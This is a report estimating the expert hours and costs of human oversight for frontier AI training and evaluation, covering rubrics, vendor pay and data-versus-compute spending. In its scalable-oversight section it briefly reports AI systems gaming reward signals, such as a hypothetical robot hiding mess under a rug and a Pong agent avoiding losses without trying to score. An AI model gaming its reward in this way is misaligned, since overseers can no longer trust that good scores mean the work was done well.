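# How much expert time oversight of frontier AI models would require

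## What expert oversight consists of and how its hours are counted

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Building one takes computing power, a great deal of text, and human work. Developers pay doctors, lawyers, engineers, mathematicians and other specialists to write answers for a model to imitate, grade what the model produces, and write the problems it trains on and the tests used to measure it. The basic unit of this work is the expert judgment, in which a qualified person assesses one piece of AI work, for example by grading, ranking or correcting it. An expert hour is one paid hour of such a person's work on training or evaluating a model. The industry uses the term human data for everything people are paid to produce in this way, whether answers, ratings, tasks or criteria.

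### Where people enter the making of a model

A model first goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This stage needs few expert judgments because the text already exists. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior and skill through examples, ratings and rewards. Specialists write example answers that the model trains to reproduce. They also rate answers or pick the better of two, and developers commonly train a second model on those judgments so that it can score far more answers than people could read.

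A newer kind of post-training lets the model act in a training environment, which is a simulated workplace or problem, and rewards it for success. A verifier scores the attempts, so no human has to look at each one. The verifier can be a program, a proof checker or a list of criteria that another model applies. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a medical environment of this kind, though it was built as a test and not for training. The model works inside a hospital record system with de-identified patients. In a typical task it looks up laboratory results, orders a drug or a scan and writes a note, with 27 calls to the record system and other tools on average. The 100 tasks contain 670 checkpoints. At some of them a program checks the record for a prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency; at others a model grades the reasoning against written criteria. Physicians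 grade none of the attempts. Their time went into preparation, when eleven of them reviewed the tasks in several rounds.

Specialists also write the tests that developers and outside researchers run on finished models. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) built a small test from five clinical scenarios in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. Clinicians drafted a reference answer to each scenario, and the team turned the answers into a rubric, a list of 184 weighted criteria with 25 to 62 per scenario.

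### One judgment: a physician grades a treatment plan

*An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes GatorOnco, a model that a University of Florida team trained to plan cancer treatment. The team collected three plans for each of 79 patients: one from GatorOnco, one from a general-purpose model, and the one oncologists had written. Five oncologists then graded the 237 plans without knowing where each came from. At 8 billion parameters, GatorOnco is far from the frontier, but larger developers pay for this kind of grading.

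To grade a plan, an oncologist has to understand the patient's case (the stage and site of the tumor, biomarkers, other illnesses) and compare the proposed treatment with the current guidelines. This requires keeping up with frequent changes. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines the study used, made 241 updates to 88 guidelines in 2024. The oncologist then scores the plan from one to five on each of correctness, agreement with current guidelines, safety, readability and completeness.

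All of that is one expert judgment, even though it produces five scores. Other researchers divide the grade differently. In *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning*, senior oncologists gave each plan a single overall score, from 1 for infeasible to 5 for full agreement with clinical judgment. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), specialist physicians rated plans on 15 separate criteria. The number of scores is a poor measure of the work involved, since the physician reads the case once either way.

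If all five Florida oncologists graded every plan, the study took 1,185 judgments. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.85 for completeness but only 0.63 for correctness and 0.65 for safety. Disagreement of this size on correctness and safety, which matter most to a patient, is a good reason to collect more than one judgment per plan. Lyu and colleagues do not report how many minutes a grade took, a common omission in this literature.

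### Time to do the work and time to judge it

Completion time is how long a skilled human would need to do a task, such as writing the treatment plan. Checking time is how long a qualified human needs to judge another person's or a model's work on that task. Researchers have measured completion time far more carefully than checking time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, timed software professionals for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks ranged from picking out a script among four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a program for testing stock trades (eight hours). They used these times to define a model's time horizon, the completion time of tasks that it finishes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in early 2025, and later models have far longer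 ones.

The timed attempts in this work took 2,529 hours, none of them spent on judging, because programs scored every task. Completion time also depends heavily on the person. On a set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. How checking time grows with task length has to be measured separately. A single number, the checking exponent, can summarize this growth. It is 0 if checking time stays constant and 1 if it grows in proportion to completion time.

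### The identity

The total follows from a short piece of bookkeeping:

**total hours = (items judged × judgments per item × checking time ÷ assistance factor) + hours spent writing tasks**

The assistance factor is the expert time a judgment takes without AI help divided by the time it takes with help, at the same quality. A factor of 1 means the help saves no time.

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants 1,000 treatment plans, each graded by two physicians. A grade takes half an hour unaided, and AI help halves that, so the assistance factor is 2. Grading then takes 1,000 × 2 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 500 hours. The developer also commissions 100 new tasks at five hours each, which adds another 500 hours. The total is 1,000 hours, or half a full-time year of 2,000 hours. If the plans were so intricate that an unaided grade took four hours, and nothing else changed, grading would rise to 4,000 hours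 and the total to 4,500.

The average number of expert judgments per item is rarely a whole number. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, two physicians judged each answer and a third joined the discussion when they disagreed, so the average falls between two and three and rises with the rate of disagreement.

A verifier moves expert hours from grading outputs to writing the criteria for grading them. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for an AI system that drafts medical notes. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five drafts, marked the best and the worst, and wrote criteria that would reproduce that judgment. The clinicians spent 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics, an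 average of 17.7 minutes each. A model then applied rubrics to the system's notes and produced more than 216,000 scores. The clinicians' time averages about 15 seconds per score, or somewhat more if scores based on model-written rubrics are excluded.

The 17.7-minute figure depends on what the hours are divided by. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and the final set used 1,646 of them. The same 919 hours come to 9.5 minutes per rubric written or 33.5 minutes per rubric used, and the larger number matters most to a buyer. The company that makes the note-drafting system paid for the study, but that gives it no obvious reason to overstate the hours.

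In the companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), the clinicians said that treatment decisions, such as changing a drug or ordering a scan, were hard to turn into criteria. Cancer cases also took them longer.

### Scalable oversight

The fear that people could not keep up with this work is about ten years old. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called the problem scalable oversight and illustrated it with a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy a user would be after examining the result closely for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can do well on that signal by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper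 suggested using a "limited oversight budget" on a small number of thorough evaluations and letting the system learn which quick signals predict them. In the terms of the identity, checking time per item stays at several hours and the number of items judged falls.

A year later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how far that number could fall. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with simulated robots and Atari video games. A person watched two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second model, the reward predictor, learned to assign each clip a total reward, R₁ or R₂, so that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 came out as

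P(1 preferred) = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

The system then practiced against the predictor's rewards, while people went on judging a trickle of new clips.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," by Christiano and colleagues, raters took three to five seconds on an average comparison. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons and had more mixed results. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers themselves less than an hour. Each task with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, though the abstract of the conference version puts the share at about 0.1%. The researchers estimated that an Atari game required about $36 of labor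 at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing, and concluded that cutting the human share much further would bring little benefit.

The low totals depended on checks that took a few seconds and raters who needed no training. Contractors got only one or two sentences of instruction, since judging whether a robot has landed on its feet takes no expertise. A clinician in the study by Shah and colleagues spent about 18 minutes on a case, some 250 times as long as a rater spent on a pair of clips, although those minutes include writing the criteria. Christiano and colleagues found that, beyond a certain clip length, raters' time grew roughly in line with length. They could keep their clips short, but a clinician can't assess a treatment plan in two-second pieces.

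The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) still gives the high cost of frequent human evaluation as a motive for the research, while *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines scalable oversight as supervising models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. This is a different problem, because the identity assumes that a qualified person who takes enough time will reach a sound verdict. If nobody can reach one, adding expert hours does not help.

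### Teaching, measuring and checking behavior

Published figures on expert labor often lump together three uses of it. Experts teach a model a skill when their answers, rankings or verifiers feed its training. They measure the skill when they write or grade a test. They check behavior when they look for conduct that would be unacceptable however skilled the model is, such as a confident answer that overlooks an emergency. (Checking time applies to all three, since it is simply the time a judgment takes.)

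The Florida project contains the first two in separate batches. Oncologists annotated 395 patient cases, with at least two on each case. The team used 316 cases for development and kept 79 for the test. The oncologists also helped design the verifier for training. The verifier gives no reward if the model picks the wrong type of treatment. If the type is right, the reward is 1 point plus half the overlap between the model's drugs and the experts' drugs, where overlap is twice the number of shared drugs divided by the combined length of the two lists. Suppose the experts chose FOLFOX, a combination of three drugs, and the model chose CAPOX, which has two and shares one with FOLFOX. The overlap is 2 × 1 ÷ 5 = 0.4 and the reward is 1.2 out of a possible 1.5.

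Rankings used to teach a model also have to be collected throughout training as the model changes, while a rubric for measuring it can be reused. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons gathered only at the start of training worked poorly, because the system's behavior moved away from what people had judged. In the game Pong, one system trained this way learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score. Shah and colleagues used their rubrics on seven versions of the same product, but the later versions scored so close to the maximum that it was hard to tell good notes apart with them.

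| Work | Use of the human time | Amount published | Time published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Teaching, by non-experts | 700 to 5,500 comparisons for a standard task | 30 minutes to 5 hours per task |
| Lyu and colleagues | Teaching | 316 annotated cases | None |
| Lyu and colleagues | Measuring | 237 plans, five graders | None |
| Shah and colleagues | Measuring | 3,108 accepted rubrics | 919 hours, including reading the cases |
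| Kwa and colleagues | Measuring | Over 800 timed attempts | 2,529 hours of doing tasks, none of judging |
| OpenAI | Measuring and checking behavior | Over 700,000 reviewed responses | None |

The largest count in the table, 700,000 reviews, comes from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). More than 260 physicians have reviewed example answers to health questions for accuracy, clarity, due caution and missed signs that a patient needs care. Their comments become rubrics that researchers use to measure later models, so the same review can be used both to check behavior and to measure skill. OpenAI adds that a physician reviews a new response "every few minutes", but we can't tell from the gap between reviews how long each one takes. At one minute each, 700,000 reviews would take about 11,700 hours, or six full-time years, and at ten minutes each they would take 58 full-time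 years.

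## What an expert hour and an expert judgment cost

Developers buy much of their expert labor from data vendors, which recruit specialists as independent contractors and sell the answers, ratings and tasks they produce. Most of the public figures on pay come from one vendor, Mercor, which has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures are what contractors earn, which is less than what developers pay.

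### Averages and advertised rates

*Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Mercor's page for applicants puts its experts' average pay at $111 an hour, and that its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company the average was around $125. In November 2026, however, Mercor's home page listed an "average contracted rate" of $90. The company doesn't explain how it calculates any of these numbers. The $90 may count every contract once, while the $111 may count every hour worked, giving more weight to well-paid specialists with long assignments, but this is a guess. The gap of more than 20% between these two averages is a reason to treat both with caution.

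Job advertisements give pay ranges, and the top of a range can be far above what most people earn. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for its network of physicians, but its standing listing for board-certified doctors, *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, offers $115 to $150. Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* lists $55 to $150 or more, with corporate, regulatory and patent specialists at $100 to $150 and generalist projects starting at $55. Mercor's *Legal Expert* offers $70 to $90 to lawyers who write test tasks from contracts and court filings. One Italian lawyer told Fast Company that his assignments start at about $80.

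Mercor advertises higher pay for investment bankers than it reports having paid in the past. They can earn $130 to $180 an hour according to *Explore AI training roles for finance experts*, a Mercor page meant to attract applicants, while Mercor's *Investment Banking Expert* lists past rates of $100 to $130. Rates may have risen between the two.

The highest numbers in the press are also advertised rates. Bloomberg's October 2026 survey of listings, which PYMNTS summarizes, found rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for software engineers. A year earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Surge AI, another vendor, offered startup chief executives and venture capital partners as much as $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. A listing at $400 may be for one person and a few hours of work.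 EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* notes that such listings don't show how common specialist assignments are or how steadily contractors get paid hours.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* provides an outside check on vendors' figures. The site, a job board, collects the vendors' public listings every hour and calculates the median advertised rate on each platform. The data doesn't show what workers were actually paid, but it covers many vendors, and using medians means that one unusually high listing has little effect. The table shows its figures for the four weeks to 4 December 2026 next to Mercor's ranges.

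| Field | Mercor's advertised range, per hour | Median advertised rate, lowest to highest platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $110–250 (physicians) | $37–180 (includes nursing) |
| Law | $55–150 or more | $20–141 |
| Finance | $50–180 | $18–180 (includes accounting) |
| Software | — | $30–110 |

Pay depends more on the platform than on the field. Some of the difference between platforms arises because they recruit in different countries, but most of it remains when AITraining.jobs counts only jobs open to US residents. For those jobs, in the combined category of law, medicine and finance, median pay is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The two companies are probably buying different kinds of work within that category.

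General raters earn much less. Mercor's compilation of salary data from Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed, cited by Dagens PS, gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers in general and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. Anthropic told AFP that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labelers. Pay also varies by task within a profession. Mercor has advertised $85 an hour for an accounting expert but offered accountants $39 to take part in a research survey about their occupation.

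### From the expert's pay to the client's price

The payout share is the part of a vendor's gross revenue that reaches the experts. Mercor's first client paid $500 a week for a software developer, and Mercor paid the developer roughly 70% of that, or $350, according to Fortune (2025). The investment research firm Sacra puts the company's current share at 60 to 70% (*Mercor*). The client's price is the expert's pay divided by the payout share, so an expert who earns $111 an hour costs the client about $171 at a 65% share, $159 at 70% and $185 at 60%.

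Mercor's public figures allow a rough check on that share. The company says it pays out more than $4 million a day, and Sacra puts its gross revenue in June 2026 at an annual rate of $2 billion. Payouts are 73% of revenue if Mercor pays that amount every day of the year, or 52% if it pays only on 260 working days. Fortune (2026) reported payouts of about $2 million a day around the turn of the year. Against annualized revenue of $760 million, that gives 96% or 68% on the same two assumptions. Sacra's range is plausible if the daily figure refers to working days, but the check is too rough to narrow it. No comparable share is public for Surge AI or most other vendors, and theirs could be quite different.

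The remaining 30 to 40% pays for everything the vendor does itself, including recruiting and vetting. Under Mercor's referral program, a person who brings in an expert earns 20% of that expert's pay until the bonus reaches four times the expert's hourly rate, which takes 20 hours of work. For an expert at $111 an hour, the bonus is at most $444, which is a large share of the cost of a short project but a small share for a job that lasts months. Vetting is cheap by comparison, because an AI system conducts the interview and the process takes an applicant about 20 minutes. Mercor also verifies the licenses of doctors and lawyers. Contractors install software that tracks their working time, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

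Second reviews and rejected work add paid hours to each judgment the client can use. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, describes the work of a writer, under the name Katya, on a Mercor project. She and several hundred others wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for a good answer. Each task took hours and then went to another worker for review. The client pays for both people's time but gets only one item.

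Experts bear some of the costs themselves. Katya's project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She was not paid for the time she had set aside. Dagens PS describes a worker who lost $3,000 in pay when a platform closed their account over cheating, which the worker denies. Some jobs pay by the task. Mercor's *Finance Expert* pays $1,750 to $2,150 per completed investment banking task, which equals roughly 10 to 16 hours at the $130 to $180 an hour Mercor advertises for bankers. A banker who needs 25 hours therefore earns less than the advertised hourly rate. These arrangements keep the client's price down, but an expert's earnings per hour of effort can fall well below the posted rate.

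### The price of one judgment

Multiplying the hourly rate by the time an expert needs to check a piece of work gives the price per judgment. GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, consists of realistic work products from 44 occupations, and experts needed 109 minutes on average to judge one. At the US median wages for those occupations, each judgment costs $86, or about $47 an hour, excluding vendor fees and any premium for scarce skills. How far the 109-minute figure generalizes depends partly on how GDPval timed its graders, which this report discusses later with the other evidence on checking time.

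At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, 109 minutes of checking costs 111 × 109 ÷ 60, or about $202. If experts receive 65% of what the client pays, the client pays about $310. The $86 and $310 figures cover the same number of minutes, so the difference comes entirely from who does the checking and who arranges it.

Buyers often want more than one opinion on an item, and using three independent judges brings the price to about $931. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

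| Hourly pay | Expert's pay for 109 minutes | Client's price at a 65% payout share | Price with three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 (general AI trainers) | $56 | $87 | $260 |
| $47 (US median wages, GDPval's occupations) | $86 | $132 | $397 |
| $90 (Mercor's home page) | $164 | $252 | $755 |
| $111 (Mercor's page for applicants) | $202 | $310 | $931 |
| $125 (Foody's figure) | $227 | $349 | $1,048 |
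| $250 (top of Mercor's physician range) | $454 | $699 | $2,096 |

If each judge reaches the right verdict 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, so tripling the price only halves the error rate. The gain is smaller if the judges share a blind spot, such as reliance on an outdated guideline. Bringing in the third judge only when the first two disagree lowers the price, to about $713 per item if they disagree on 30% of items.

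The $310 also assumes that every judgment is accepted and that nobody reviews it. A fuller version of the calculation is

**price per accepted judgment = hourly pay × (checking time + review time) ÷ (acceptance rate × payout share)**

Vendors don't publish review times or acceptance rates, so the inputs here are hypothetical. If a second expert reviews each judgment in a quarter of the time the first spent on it, and the vendor pays for all the work but the client accepts only 90% of it, the price per judgment rises from $310 to about $431. If the vendor doesn't pay for rejected work, the price is about $388. Either way, one reviewed judgment costs less than half as much as three unreviewed ones. A client who already pays three judges may not need a reviewer, because a careless judge will tend to stand out from the other two.

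At $111 an hour, a rating that takes one minute costs $1.85 in pay and $2.85 to the client, or about $8.50 to the client with three raters. With a general rater at $31 an hour, the client pays about 80 cents per rating. For a million dollars, a developer could buy roughly 1.25 million of these general ratings or 3,200 expert judgments of the GDPval kind, enough to cover about 1,070 items with three judges each. The expert judgment costs more mainly because it takes 109 times as long, while the difference in hourly pay accounts for less than a factor of four.

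Rubrics also lower the cost of a score. At $111 an hour and the same payout share, the 17.7 minutes clinicians spent per accepted rubric in Shah and colleagues' study would cost a client about $50. The clinicians' time comes to about 70 cents per score, before the cost of running the model. Nobody reports that these clinicians earned $111 an hour, and specialists in short supply would cost more.

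### Average pay since 2024

There is no published average for 2024. Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers* reports that developers paid doctors, lawyers and PhDs $50 to $100 an hour when they first turned to such experts for complex reasoning tasks. After that, the main record is Mercor's own figures. Its website gave an average of $86 in January 2026, according to Fortune. By about the middle of the year Mercor was citing more than $95, and later the $111 on its page for applicants. EconoTimes gives $110 for October without naming a source. The rise from $86 to $111 is 29% in less than a year, but the rise from $86 to the $90 "contracted rate" in November is 5%.

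Individual listings show much less movement. Mercor's *Doctors (MD and DO)* (2025) offered doctors $130 to $150 an hour in July 2025, plus a weekly bonus of $30 an hour for top performers. The more recent listing for board-certified physicians offers $115 to $150 and lists no bonus. Mercor's *Contract Legal Counsel*, from autumn 2025, offered lawyers $110 to $130, and a comparable listing a year later offered $100 to $150. These are single advertisements, and the projects behind them may differ. Still, a 29% raise for the typical doctor or lawyer would probably show up more clearly in these listings.

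A change in the mix of work could explain the difference. If a vendor's paid hours are split evenly between generalists at $40 and specialists at $132, the average is $86. If the specialists' share grows to 77%, the average rises to $111 even though nobody's pay has changed. A change in the mix can also hide a pay increase. If specialists' pay rises by 30%, to $172, while their share of the hours falls to 35%, the average is still $86, and a buyer who relied on it would miss a steep increase in the price of the people who are hardest to find.

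A single large project can shift the average hourly pay across Mercor's listings. On listings open at around the same time, the company reported 519 lawyers hired in a month at $100 to $150 an hour, 160 accounting experts at $85, and 124 people for occupational surveys at $37 to $57. Using the midpoint of each pay range and assuming everyone works the same number of hours, the average is about $105 with the legal project and $68 without it. Estimates of what more specialized oversight will cost therefore need to start from the rate and hours in each field rather than a company-wide average.

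## What AI developers spend on human data, beside their spending on compute

Developers of frontier models don't publish what they spend on human data, so outsiders estimate it from vendors' revenue and leaked budgets. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang calculated that vendors' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of the compute (chip time) used to train that year's leading models. The true ratio affects how much expert oversight developers could afford. A developer that spends a few percent of its budget on human data could buy several times as many expert hours without changing much else, but one that already spends most of its budget on it would find a large rise in checking time hard to pay for.

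### Vendor revenue from 2024 to 2026

Surge AI and Scale AI were the largest vendors in 2024. SiliconANGLE (2025), relaying a Reuters report, put Surge's annual revenue at more than $1 billion, and Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) gives $1.2 billion for 2024. Scale took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Zhu and Kang. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, and Google and OpenAI ended key contracts with it. Forbes projects that Scale's revenue will pass $1 billion in 2026, but Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* attributes part of that revenue to new contracts with large companies and government agencies. In December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs on the team that serves frontier developers.

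Some of the business Scale lost probably went to Mercor, as SiliconANGLE suggested at the time. Sacra estimates Mercor's annualized revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million a year later and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, grew even faster. Its annualized revenue from AI training rose from $5–10 million in the spring of 2025 to $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion that spring, according to The Information. At the end of August its chief executive, Garrett Lord, still put it at about $1 billion and said $2 billion was within reach, according to Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives the only figure for Surge in 2025, $1.4 billion, but this profile appeared in a minor outlet and is weaker evidence than the rest.

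| Vendor | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion, full year | $1.4 billion, full year | — |
| Scale AI | $870 million, full year | $2 billion, company's expectation before the Meta deal | Over $1 billion, projection for the year |
| Mercor | $34.6 million, annualized, December | About $361 million, full year; $760 million, annualized, December | $614 million, first half; $3 billion, annualized, October |
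| Handshake (AI training only) | — | $5–10 million, annualized, spring | $550 million, annualized, January; about $1 billion, spring and August |

Most of these figures are gross revenue, which is everything clients pay. Net revenue is what the vendor has left after paying its experts. Handshake pays out 60 to 70% of its roughly $1 billion, which leaves about $300 million. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* describes gross counting as common practice in the industry, including at Surge and Scale. Gross revenue is the right measure of what clients spend, but reporters sometimes confuse it with net revenue. Inc. Russia reported that micro1, a smaller vendor, keeps 60 to 70% of its $500 million in gross revenue and has net revenue of $150 million to $200 million. Keeping that share would leave micro1 at least $300 million, so 60 to 70% must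 be what the experts receive.

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is a second source of confusion. It is typically the past month's revenue multiplied by 12, according to The Information. Mercor's $3 billion run rate is based on one month's sales of $250 million, which its chief executive announced in November, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. When a company grows this quickly, its run rate is far higher than the money it has received. Documents seen by The Information show that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. That implies about $361 million for 2025, less than half of the run rate at the end of that year. If monthly sales rose evenly from June to October and then stayed level, Mercor would bill about $2 billion in 2026, a third less than its $3 billion run rate.

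The sum of the headline figures doesn't match what clients paid in any year. It can count one client's budget twice, because a developer that moved from Scale to Mercor in mid-2025 appears in both Scale's older figures and Mercor's newer ones. The vendors also have different kinds of clients. Makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, while Scale's recent contracts include the Mayo Clinic and a law firm.

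For 2025 alone, the four vendors' totals add up to roughly $2.7 billion to $4 billion from all clients. Surge accounts for $1.4 billion and Mercor for $361 million. Handshake probably billed between $100 million and $200 million, depending on how its growth was spread over the year. Scale's figure is the most uncertain. It could plausibly be anywhere from $870 million, its 2024 revenue, to the $2 billion it expected before it lost Google and OpenAI as clients.

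### What OpenAI and Anthropic planned to spend

Some figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from leaked plans. The Information reported that both companies were teaching models to use workplace software such as Salesforce and Cerner's health records, which requires training environments as well as experts to demonstrate and check the work. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog's summary of The Information's reporting. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, while ForkLog gives the figure as "up to" $1 billion. Neither source reports what Anthropic went on to spend.

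Another leaked forecast for OpenAI contradicts the $8 billion figure. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* reports that the company expects to spend $500 million on training data in the current year and about $200 million annually in later years. That forecast may be older, or its "training data" may exclude environments and tests. But a developer that expected to need fewer experts each year would also plan for this spending to fall, so the forecast can't be dismissed.

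Part of the money for environments goes to software builders outside the four vendors. One of them, Fleet, makes copies of office applications for models to practice on and was in talks to raise money at a valuation of around $750 million, according to The Information. Surge, Scale and Mercor have also begun building environments, so some of their revenue now comes from software. The Information reported that OpenAI has a central data team, while at some companies individual teams or researchers sign their own contracts, each worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. A developer without a central team may have trouble adding up its own spending.

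### The claim that human data costs more than compute

Zhu and Kang's ratio divides the estimated revenue of major data labeling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, by the publicly reported compute costs of training six models released in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. As they state in a footnote, they count only each model's final training run, the one that produces the released model. They don't list the amounts in the text, but a rough estimate is possible. Surge and Scale together took in about $2.07 billion in 2024, and dividing that by the ratio of 3.1 gives about $670 million for all six runs.

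The two sums cover different things. Vendor revenue includes payments from every client, whether or not that client trained one of the six models. It also includes payments for test sets, data that developers tried and discarded, and data for models released the following year. The compute figure excludes the equivalent costs of experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. The comparison therefore sets developers' entire spending on human data against a small part of their spending on compute.

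Zhu and Kang also report that data labeling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. If the vendors' combined revenue had grown 88-fold, it would have been about $24 million in 2023, which is hard to believe of a group that included Scale. The 88 is probably an average of the companies' separate growth rates, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor largely drives it. A company that starts from $1 million can multiply its revenue many times without much effect on the group's total.

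Zhu and Kang's strongest-looking case is MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model whose developer described its training in detail. MiniMax used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and spent about $500,000 on compute. Zhu and Kang assume that each sample would cost $100 if a person had labeled it, so the data would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. At the same price, the 600 annotations for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would cost $60,000, or 167 times the $360 spent on compute. They add that even at $10 per sample, the data would cost about three times as much as the compute for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

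The result depends entirely on the assumed price per sample. MiniMax's compute cost $3.57 per sample, so human data costs more than compute only if the average sample costs more than that. A price of $100 is reasonable for original work by a specialist. It covers about 35 minutes at $171 an hour, which is what a client pays for an expert who earns $111 an hour. But a math problem with a known answer costs next to nothing to collect, and one generated by another model costs only the compute. MiniMax doesn't itemize its labeling costs, so outsiders don't know its mix of samples. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If true, this would make it less likely that people wrote most of MiniMax's data, though the exchanges may have had nothing to do with M1.

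### The comparison with all research compute

A developer's research compute budget covers both experiments and final training runs, and the experiments cost far more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, they took research compute spending from the companies' public-offering filings. They estimated the cost of final runs from the computation each released model took, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax share depends heavily on a rough guess for one video model and falls to about 12% without that model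 family.

On this basis the 2024 ratio reverses, because the combined revenue of Surge and Scale from all their clients was about 40% of what OpenAI alone spent on research compute.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered salaries, offices and everything else as well as human data, so Anthropic must have spent much less on human data than on research compute. Epoch calls these figures somewhat speculative, since they come from press reports of the company's accounts, but only very large errors could make human data the larger expense.

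Leaked financial documents reported by TechSpot show that OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and that $10.59 billion of the 2025 amount went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing. The total overstates research compute because it includes salaries and presumably human data. The payments to Microsoft are a better estimate, though they may miss other suppliers. As a check, if Denain and Wu are right, research compute was about 64% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024, and the same share in 2025 would be $12.3 billion.

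| Comparison | Human data | Compute | Data ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, 2024: vendors against six final runs | About $2.1 billion | About $0.7 billion (implied) | 3.1 |
| 2024: Surge and Scale against OpenAI's research compute | $2.07 billion | $5 billion | 0.41 |
| 2025: four vendors against research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.7–4.0 billion | $14.7 billion | 0.19–0.27 |
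| 2025: OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments against its payments to Microsoft | $1 billion | $10.6 billion | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1: assumed labeling cost against its own training | $14 million | $0.5 million | 28 |
| MiniMax-M1: assumed labeling cost against a year of MiniMax's research compute | $14 million | $141 million | 0.10 |

The third row still overstates spending on human data relative to compute, because it counts money from every client of the four vendors but compute at only two developers. Adding Google, Meta and xAI to the compute column would lower the ratio further. The OpenAI row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, though it uses planned spending for data and actual spending for compute.

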